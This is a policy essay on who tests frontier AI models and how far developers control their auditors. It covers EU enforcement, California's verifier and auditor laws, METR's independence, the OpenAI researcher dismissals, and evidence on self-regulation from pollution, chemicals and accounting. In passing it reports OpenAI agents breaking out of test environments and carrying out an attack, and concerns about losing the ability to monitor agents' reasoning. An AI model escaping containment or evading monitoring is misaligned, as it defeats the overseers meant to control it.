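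Companies could also influence the Code by threatening not to sign it. A voluntary code with no major signatories would have embarrassed the Commission, so the drafters had a reason to avoid terms that OpenAI or Google would refuse. This pressure would have existed even without an explicit threat.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it probably objected to the rules on transparency or copyright rather than to outside evaluation.

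Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Under Article 55(2), a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Meta could try to do this with internal tests alone, and the Commission would have to decide whether they were adequate. Meta has more freedom than the signatories over how it tests, but less certainty that the Commission will accept the result.

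### Enforcement since August 2026

For the Code's first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

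The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

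The questions about external evaluations let the Commission check how companies use the Code's exceptions. A developer that claimed it could find no qualified evaluator might now have to show how hard it had looked. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

The Commission's tone also hardened after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it.

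How well the AI Office can use them depends partly on its staff. The safety chapter's drafters wrote in a 2025 statement that the office had exceptional but few staff, and they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They expected the rules to cover between five and 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had also recommended.

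A Commission tester would have more legal power than CAISI, whose tests are voluntary. But developers in Europe do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. If its staff are too busy to examine a new model, the model can go on sale with only the tests that the developer ran or arranged.

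## Who writes the standard, picks the auditor and pays

A developer that accepts an outside check can still control much of the result. It may write the standard the auditor applies, or choose and pay the auditor and hire a different one the next year. It may also limit what the auditor sees and what the public learns. Each scheme available in late 2026 removes some of these powers, but a developer that loses one can sometimes get the same result with another.

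If a law lets licensed private verifiers, rather than developers, set the tests for dangerous models, a developer that can choose its verifier can in effect choose its standard. Suppose one verifier would allow Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, ten attempts at each network, and another would allow one. Heron's developer will hire the second, and Heron will pass, as it did under the company's own framework.

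Having more verifiers makes it easier for a developer to find one that will pass an unsafe model. If each of five verifiers had an independent 30% chance of passing the model, a developer limited to one verifier would have a 30% chance of getting it passed. A developer that could sound out all five before signing a contract would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one willing to pass it.

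### California's two laws

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses. These regulators are usually called independent verification organisations. Supporters argue, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition keeps their standards up to date.

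California adopted a voluntary version on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for approving verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, as the statute contains no safety test, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent and independent enough. The agency must also convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

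Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A developer that does will choose the verifier and may pay it "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but the verifier can still hope to be hired again.

Even when an auditor's fee is the same whatever it finds, the hope of future work can outweigh the risk of getting caught being lenient. Suppose an auditor expects $2 million a year from a client for five years, or $10 million in all. If a harsh report carries a 40% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $4 million on average. If a lenient report carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost the auditor $20 million in other business, it costs $1 million on average.

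The second law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. Once it takes full effect, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or have a financial interest likely to impair their judgement, though "reasonable compensation" from the client doesn't by itself count as such an interest. They must disclose any gaps in their access. They must give their report to the audited company, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Verifiers approved under SB 813 report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found in particular models.

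Both bills changed a lot on the way to the governor. In an early version of SB 813, a certificate from a private body would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. A later draft only had the court presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. In the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. (AI Frontiers describes SB 813 as a liability shield that failed in the legislature. The shield did fail, but the bill passed without it.)

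Removing the legal shield kept victims' right to sue but took away developers' main reason to buy an audit. A favourable report may still help a developer in court, but one that expects an unfavourable report has a reason not to order an audit, because the report might help the person suing it.

Legislators also narrowed what the audits would examine. One draft of SB 813 had auditors assess whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security under state law, but the enacted version has them assess a company's internal controls and processes. The final law also leaves out two provisions from other versions of the bill. One covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard," according to a California Assembly analysis, and the other, in drafts from the same period, had a state commission develop standards.

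AB 1405 became looser in a similar way. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the client as soon as their work on the audit ends. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association, opposed AB 1405 in August 2025, but that doesn't show that it wanted or caused this change. Legislators may have worried that a long ban would deter the few people qualified to do the work.

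On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and do key work on the register by December 2027. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) applies both dates to the register. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

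### Connecticut's pilot and Dean Ball's proposal

Connecticut's AI law sets up a multi-year pilot. AI Frontiers reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it. This benefit appears to be larger than California's, so Connecticut may attract more developers, but they also have more reason to look for a lenient verifier. Approving only a few verifiers lets the department watch each one closely. But if it approves just one or two, a poor performer may be hard to replace.

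*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving AI developers legal protection in return for accepting oversight. The government would authorise several private bodies to check whether developers met a heightened standard of care. Joining would be optional, but developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models, for example to commit fraud. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of verification. Ball wants them to supervise whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update models so often that a rule about one model quickly goes out of date.

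Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that turned his idea into model legislation and backed SB 813. His argument that a slow central regulator would cope badly with fast-changing technology is still a serious one. A private body could rewrite in a week a test that could take a legislature a year to change.

Ball's proposal depends on the bodies staying strict while competing for members, and it includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, one member's safety failure could cause the government to withdraw a body's authorisation, and every other member would then lose its legal protection. This would give members a reason to avoid careless companies. Thomas objects that the plan also allows specialised bodies with very few members, who would face little peer pressure.

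The optional protection would also be worth most to the riskiest companies. A careless developer that expects $100 million in misuse claims gains far more from joining than a careful one that expects $5 million. A strict body will therefore supervise the companies that most need supervision, but a lax one will shield them from claims by the people they harm. The government could close a lax body, but it would probably have to run its own tests to find out that the body was lax. Thomas raises a similar objection to Hadfield's regulatory markets, arguing that a government that checks whether auditors' results are valid ends up duplicating their work.

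### A standards body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation, but a brokerage can't trade securities for customers without joining it. Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants something similar for AI, explains that FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or permanently expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA, and most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.

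FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's, and comes from industry fees. It has more than 3,000 members, so the average member contributes less than about $430,000, and FINRA can anger one of them without putting much of its budget at risk. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. With equal fees, each would supply about 8% of the budget, and if fees rose with revenue, the largest might supply a third. Such a body would find it much harder to punish its biggest member, especially if that member could leave.

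Under the Hassabis plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, so they could leave. His body would therefore begin without the compulsory membership that gives FINRA its power. Thomas wants membership to be compulsory from the start and a new federal agency to be able to overrule the body. He would build the body out of the Frontier Model Forum, which includes every major American laboratory except xAI, and give each member company a seat on the board alongside independent directors. With 12 company seats, the independent directors would need 13 to have a majority.

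FINRA can also make minor rule changes that take effect as soon as it publishes them, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would update AI testing benchmarks the same way, which is sensible when an old benchmark has become too easy. But if a body under its members' influence relaxed a test, a developer could release a model under the relaxed version weeks before the agency reversed the change. The release would be harder to undo than a broker's mistake, because a broker can refund a customer but nobody can recall a downloadable model. A safer rule would let the body tighten tests immediately but require approval before it loosened them.

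Self-regulation in finance has failed seriously even with federal oversight. In the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal, share dealers avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide, and the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards. Bernie Madoff ran his fraud among thousands of other supervised firms. Thomas replies that a dozen AI developers would be much easier to watch. Having fewer firms would probably help, but each AI developer is far more complicated than a typical small brokerage.

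*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about a body that would test models before deployment. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals would have the necessary skills and wouldn't depend on the tested company's fees. But they might be too harsh, because they would gain if a competitor's release were delayed, or too lenient, because that competitor would test their own models next. They would also learn each other's secrets.

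### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access" so the teams could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments, and Anthropic promised to do this. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

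Embedding gives evaluators the most access, so they might notice much more than evaluators who receive a finished model for 30 days. If Heron's developer ran 20 trials, disliked the result and ran another 20, an evaluator who could read internal messages might find the first set. But embedding does little about the standard, because the evaluator verifies commitments that the company chose. The company also picks the evaluator and agrees the terms on which the evaluator may publish.

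Much of that access depends on employees willing to explain what the evaluator is looking at. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, and had given him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

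OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It said in a statement that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a critical commentary by thezvi, reports that OpenAI also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI has not said publicly what else the researchers did.

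The public evidence doesn't settle which side is right. OpenAI and the three people it dismissed each have an interest in their own version. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, not contact with METR. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The agreement OpenAI announced with METR in November counts against that fear, at least for now.

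Even if the dismissals were fair, they may make embedding less effective. An OpenAI engineer who doesn't know what the three did can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may answer questions as briefly as possible. A written list of what employees may share would help the engineer and protect the company's secrets. A law could go further and forbid companies from punishing anyone for answering an official auditor. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's misconduct, but that protection doesn't cover a developer's employees who talk to the auditor.

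### Evaluators' money and connections

METR has funding commitments of about $71 million, roughly seven times the federal testing centre's yearly budget, although the commitments may cover several years. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). However, companies give it computing credits, which save it money even if nobody counts them as funding.

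Curi also reports personal ties between evaluators and AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and federal official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation finished. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Evaluators answer that the research community has always been small, which is true, and that former laboratory staff are well suited to the work. A rule against all such ties would leave very few people to do it.

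METR refuses developers' money but still faces pressure. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they would keep working with it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This is unusually good evidence because the admission could hurt METR's reputation. Even an evaluator with independent funding has to keep developers happy if they can refuse it access.

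### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control in India. Certain plants in the state of Gujarat had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

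The researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for the new system, while the others hired auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee higher than most plants usually paid. Independent technicians then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants, so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

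Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more honestly under the new system, which suggests that incentives rather than better auditors made the difference. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

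In the earlier example, random assignment would remove the $4 million cost of a harsh report, because the client has no say in next year's auditor. The $1 million risk of scandal would then be enough to make an honest report more profitable for the auditor, and repeat measurements increase that risk. But the experiment introduced random assignment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from each. A government that copied only one of them might get a much smaller effect.

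Some of the conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce for AI:

- The plants had a public legal limit and a pollutant that a second technician could measure again. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how it scored cheating that two honest evaluators could disagree by more than a dishonest one would need to lie.
- Gujarat had enough auditors to draw from. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and one that specialises in biological weapons can't simply replace one that specialises in cyberattacks.
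- An auditor could measure what came out of a chimney. A developer can hide test results or supply a weaker version of its model, and an evaluator may need months to learn where to look.
- The regulator received the reports and could punish the plants. An honest report under AB 1405 goes to the developer, which may do nothing about it.

There may also be less room for improvement than in Gujarat, where auditors routinely falsified readings. There is no comparable evidence against METR or Apollo Research. Commercial auditors who enter the market when Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028 may behave more like Gujarat's, because they will depend on fees from a few very large clients.

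### Four ways to loosen the developer's hold

The table compares the main remedies for a developer's control over its auditor.

| Remedy | Developer's choice of auditor | Auditor's dependence on the developer's money | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Ends it | Remains, unless the fees also come from a pool | Few qualified auditors |
| Pooled fees | Remains, unless someone else assigns auditors | Falls, though auditors still depend on the industry | Auditors may still compete for clients |
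| Compulsory insurance | Insurer can choose, but the developer chooses the insurer | Insurer pays, out of the developer's premiums | Cover is tiny compared with the worst harms |
| Government testers | Ends it | Ends it | Small budgets and political control |

Random assignment and pooled fees work best together. If developers paid into a pool but each still chose its auditor, they could direct the money to auditors they liked. If officials assigned auditors but the developer paid the bill directly, it could dispute the invoice or pay late. Replacing embedded evaluators by random draw every year would waste much of what they had learned about the company. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer couldn't end or extend, would keep most of that knowledge and still remove the evaluators' hope of winning a renewal.

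AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for accidents loses money if its assessor is too lenient, so it has a reason to hire a strict one and charge careless developers more. This works well for harms the insurer can afford. But according to Thomas, the private insurers of American nuclear plants offer only $500 million of cover, and insurers of computer networks struggled for decades to judge their clients' risks.

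A policy of that size would barely affect the developer in an earlier example, which earned $2 billion by skipping tests and added a 1% chance of disaster. The insurer's expected loss would rise by $5 million, so it might raise the premium by about that much, and the developer would pay it and skip the tests. The insurer could refuse cover, but a rival might accept the extra premium. Insurance would do much more to prevent a $200 million accident, because the insurer would have to pay for it in full.

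Developers do not choose or pay government testers, who can also see classified information about threats. But the testers depend on politicians, who control their budgets and can move their staff, as the White House planned to do at the federal testing centre. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself. Developers could also refuse to give government testers access for as long as testing remained voluntary.

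All four remedies mainly concern who does the checking, but an honest auditor can still apply a bad standard. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, including measurement standards and a duty on companies to fix what the testers find. Gujarat had a legal limit before the experiment began. The main American laws on frontier models set no equivalent limit, so an auditor with no reason to please the developer would often still be checking whether the developer had kept its own promises.

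Newsom's advisers tried to deal with most of this together. On 18 November he released recommendations from four experts, including Hadfield. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts want the state, not companies, to set baseline standards, with compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would license verifiers and could revoke their licences. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters. Hadfield supports the recommendations even though her original idea relied on competition between private regulators, much of which assignment by officials would remove.

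The panel asked the state only to consider assigning auditors, which is less than the Gujarat experiment did. CalMatters mentions no central pool for the auditors' fees, and the surcharge the panel proposed on audit fees would pay for a public computing project. Anthropic called the report encouraging on independent evaluation but did not endorse a method for choosing evaluators. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, but neither would change who picks the auditor.

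## Why self-regulation lasts or gives way: theory and other industries

California would end much of its AI developers' self-regulation if it adopted the recommendations Governor Newsom's experts made in November 2026. Other industries have faced the same prospect. Some kept the right to regulate themselves for decades, while others lost it within months of a scandal.

A self-regulation scheme lasts if the industry keeps setting and enforcing its own rules, and it works if it reduces the harm people were worried about. A scheme can do one without the other, for instance by reassuring the public for years while the harm continues.

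### Doing just enough to prevent a law

People who want a law have to learn how the harm arises, find others who agree, settle on a demand and lobby for it, all of which takes time and money. An industry can therefore head off a stricter law by restraining itself until campaigning for one is no longer worthwhile. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; final journal version 2000) presents a mathematical model of this idea, applied to pollution.

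The model has three stages. First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, if any, and they can't reverse the cut later. Second, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to pay a fixed cost to organise. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the government orders a further cut that grows with the consumers' spending and shrinks with the firms'. Third, the firms make and sell their products. Their costs depend on the total cut, Z = Z_V + Z_M, where Z_V is the voluntary part and Z_M the compulsory part.

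After a voluntary cut, consumers have less to gain from a further one, so they would spend less on lobbying for it. Firms would spend more to prevent it, because each additional cut costs them more than the last. Both effects discourage consumers from lobbying, so firms can forestall a law by cutting just enough that consumers decide not to lobby.

If organising is so expensive that consumers would never campaign, firms cut nothing. As it gets cheaper, firms have to cut more. If it gets very cheap, the cut needed to keep consumers from campaigning may cost firms more than a political fight, and they may give up on self-regulation.

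Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about lobbying, consumers and firms both do better when firms regulate themselves to forestall a law than when the two sides fight over one. Consumers avoid the cost of a campaign, and firms restrain themselves only when it is profitable. The result may still be bad for society, because lobbying in the model produces weaker rules than would be best for everyone, and self-regulation can be weaker still.

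### The same idea in numbers

A much simpler version, which is not in the paper, captures the main point. Let V_law be the value of a law to the public, V_self the value of self-regulation, p the chance that a campaign succeeds and C its cost. Groups will campaign if

p × (V_law − V_self) > C.

Suppose the law is worth 100 to the groups that want it, and a campaign for it costs 20 and has a 50% chance of success. If self-regulation is worth 50 to them, a campaign would gain them 25 on average, which exceeds the cost, so they will campaign. If self-regulation is worth 60, the average gain falls to 20, which only equals the cost, so they have no reason to campaign. If the chance of success rises to 80% and the cost falls to 10, self-regulation must be worth at least 87.5 to prevent a campaign.

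Firms then have to decide whether that much restraint costs less than resisting a campaign. Suppose each unit of value to the public costs the industry one unit, and resisting a campaign costs it 15 units in lobbying. The table compares the firms' options, including a case where only the cost of campaigning changes.

| Chance of success | Cost of campaign | Self-regulation needed | Firms' expected cost of a fight | Firms' cheaper choice |
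|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 60 | 50 + 15 = 65 | Restrain themselves |
| 80% | 10 | 87.5 | 80 + 15 = 95 | Restrain themselves |
| 50% | 5 | 90 | 50 + 15 = 65 | Fight |

In the last case, cheaper campaigning leaves the public worse off. Firms stop restraining themselves, the groups campaign, and the public can expect 45 (50 from the possible law minus 5 for the campaign), down from 60 when campaigning was expensive. Maxwell and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the full model and warn governments that paying for consumers' campaigns could backfire. The warning doesn't apply when the law also becomes much more likely to pass, because a fight then costs the firms more too.

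The inequality suggests another way a federal ceiling on state rules would benefit developers. If only Congress could pass a stricter testing law, safety groups' campaigns would cost more and succeed less often, so developers could do less testing without provoking a campaign.

### A test on toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues also tested the prediction that firms cut pollution more when regulation is more likely. They studied 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. They report that releases fell by 40% even though the government did not regulate these chemicals at the time.

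The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. Members care about pollution and are already organised, which makes campaigning easier. Pollution might itself affect who joins or where environmentalists live, so the researchers used the membership predicted from each state's education, income, voting and other characteristics. States with higher predicted membership released less pollution per dollar of goods shipped by their most polluting industries.

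This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that fear of a law caused the cuts. A well-educated state may have both more environmentalists and more modern factories. Companies also faced pressure from investors. Federal law had required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. According to research that Maxwell and colleagues cite, reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures came out, and those that lost the most later cut their releases by more than their industry peers. Congress then tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and some firms may have been preparing for rules they could no longer prevent.

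The reporting law may also have made campaigns cheaper by giving campaigners free information. The incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require from frontier developers could do the same, at least when officials make them public.

### Leaving the restraint to others

Each firm bears the burden of its own restraint, but all of them benefit if no law passes, so each would prefer that the others restrain themselves. Economists call this free-riding. The inequality leaves it out because it treats an industry as if it had a single owner.

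Suppose ten equal firms must each contribute 6 to reach the 60 that prevents a campaign. If one contributes nothing, the total falls to 54 and the groups campaign. The firm saves 6, but it now has a 50% chance of a law that would cost it 10, and it must pay 1.5 towards the industry's lobbying. Its expected cost is 6.5, so it does slightly better by contributing. Maxwell and colleagues similarly find that firms that can't coordinate may still forestall a law, provided each knows its own contribution is decisive, but they succeed in fewer circumstances than firms that act together.

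Each firm in this example contributes because campaigners would notice if it didn't. If campaigners had only a 20% chance of noticing, a firm that didn't contribute would save 6 and lose 1.3 on average. All ten firms could then sign a code of conduct and ignore it. The model rules this out by assuming that consumers see the voluntary cuts and that firms can't reverse them. Neither assumption suits AI, because outsiders see little of a developer's testing and a developer can rewrite its safety framework.

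Free-riding makes restraint harder to organise in an industry with many firms. But the number of firms also affects how hard each side would lobby, and therefore how much restraint the industry needs. Maxwell and colleagues can't say in general which effect is larger. A 1995 study they cite found that firms in industries with many competitors were more likely to join a voluntary pollution programme.

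Trade associations can coordinate firms, but they can't force anyone to join. Nash points out that a firm can benefit from an association's lobbying without becoming a member, so a demanding code gives it a reason to stay out. Associations have therefore imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public already distrusts.

The inequality also doesn't account for surprises. Within a single week, an accident such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 can make a law more likely, make campaigning cheaper and reveal that self-regulation was worth less than people thought.

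### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. A company with an excellent safety record could therefore suffer for a competitor's accident.

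The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. It required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to work towards lower pollution but did not have to reach any set level. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. These rules resemble the AI laws that require a developer to write and follow its own safety framework, except that no government enforced Responsible Care.

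Before anyone measured the programme's results, scholars disagreed about whether it could work. Some expected companies to cheat unless the association punished them. Others thought that embarrassment in front of fellow executives, new professional values and the exchange of good ideas would be enough. King and Lenox tested these views in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's chemical releases by toxicity, then compared the plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

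Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped protect these companies, because when they faced a lawsuit or an angry community they could say that they followed the industry's accepted practice. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, presumably because they had valuable reputations to protect.

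Members of the programme did not improve faster than other companies. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, and in a second, which compared each company with itself over time, membership made no significant difference. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement, but companies outside the programme made faster progress after 1990.

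The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled anyone. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another, so a trade association may be unable to punish its members severely.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found two weaknesses in this research. Few companies joined or left during the study, so comparing each company with itself over time could easily miss an effect. The data on changes in production were also unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

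Their own method deals with the problem that companies chose whether to join. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey forces a company to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper, so the company joins and all its plants enter the programme, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. The Louisiana plant's later pollution is a better guide to the effect of membership, because conditions there did not prompt the decision to join. The method fails if the company also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, though this error would make membership look better than it was.

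The final estimate, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The voluntary code may have increased pollution by relieving members of outside pressure to improve.

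Self-regulation has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar methods on 2,963 plants and concluded that membership made accidents less likely. An explosion is expensive for a company and obvious to everyone, whereas most people don't notice if a company releases somewhat more of a chemical than its competitor. If that explains the difference, self-regulation works best against harms that a company already has strong private reasons to prevent.

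From 2005, the association required its members to obtain certification from an outside body. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared accidents at 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study might have missed a modest improvement. The result is still evidence that adding outside certification to a voluntary code does not necessarily make it work.

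Responsible Care was more successful at protecting the industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to others after a major crisis, and less once the programme existed. The programme did not prevent legislation, however. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that Congress was considering changes to the Clean Air Act at about the same time and eventually required companies to do much of what Responsible Care asked for, including writing accident-prevention plans. The programme continued alongside the law.

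Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for an Australian government research council, had already identified free-riding and similar problems as weaknesses of the programme. Later American evidence on pollution mostly matched his assessment. It shows that an industry can keep a scheme going for many years even if the scheme doesn't do what its name implies.

### When self-policing is more than symbolic

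Other American evidence comes from companies that promised a regulator they would police themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which kept such promises.

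Factories were more likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with a history of breaking the law were also less likely to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

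The second finding complicates the theory of Maxwell and colleagues that firms restrain themselves because of the threat of a law. A threat may lead firms to promise restraint without practising it, because the promise alone can be enough to remove the threat. Regular inspection continues after the promise and gives the company a reason to keep it.

Companies that volunteered without a threat may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as having more conscientious managers, so the threat itself may not have weakened anyone's commitment. Even so, a legislator should probably give more weight to a company's conduct between crises than to the commitments it signs during one. These factories also had to obey detailed rules that inspectors already enforced. American AI developers face no equivalent rules, so the conditions in which self-policing worked best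 are mostly missing.

### Accountants before and after Enron

Until 2002, the American accounting firms that audited companies with publicly traded shares largely checked one another's work. This system began in 1977, when members of Congress were threatening to regulate the profession, and it is a good example of an industry restraining itself to prevent a law. Every three years, each firm had another firm review its work. A Public Oversight Board, with members from outside the profession, supervised the reviews.

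An industry that controls its overseer's funding can limit what the overseer does. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's trade association, paid for the board. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether the largest firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, but the association's section for these firms refused to fund the reviews.

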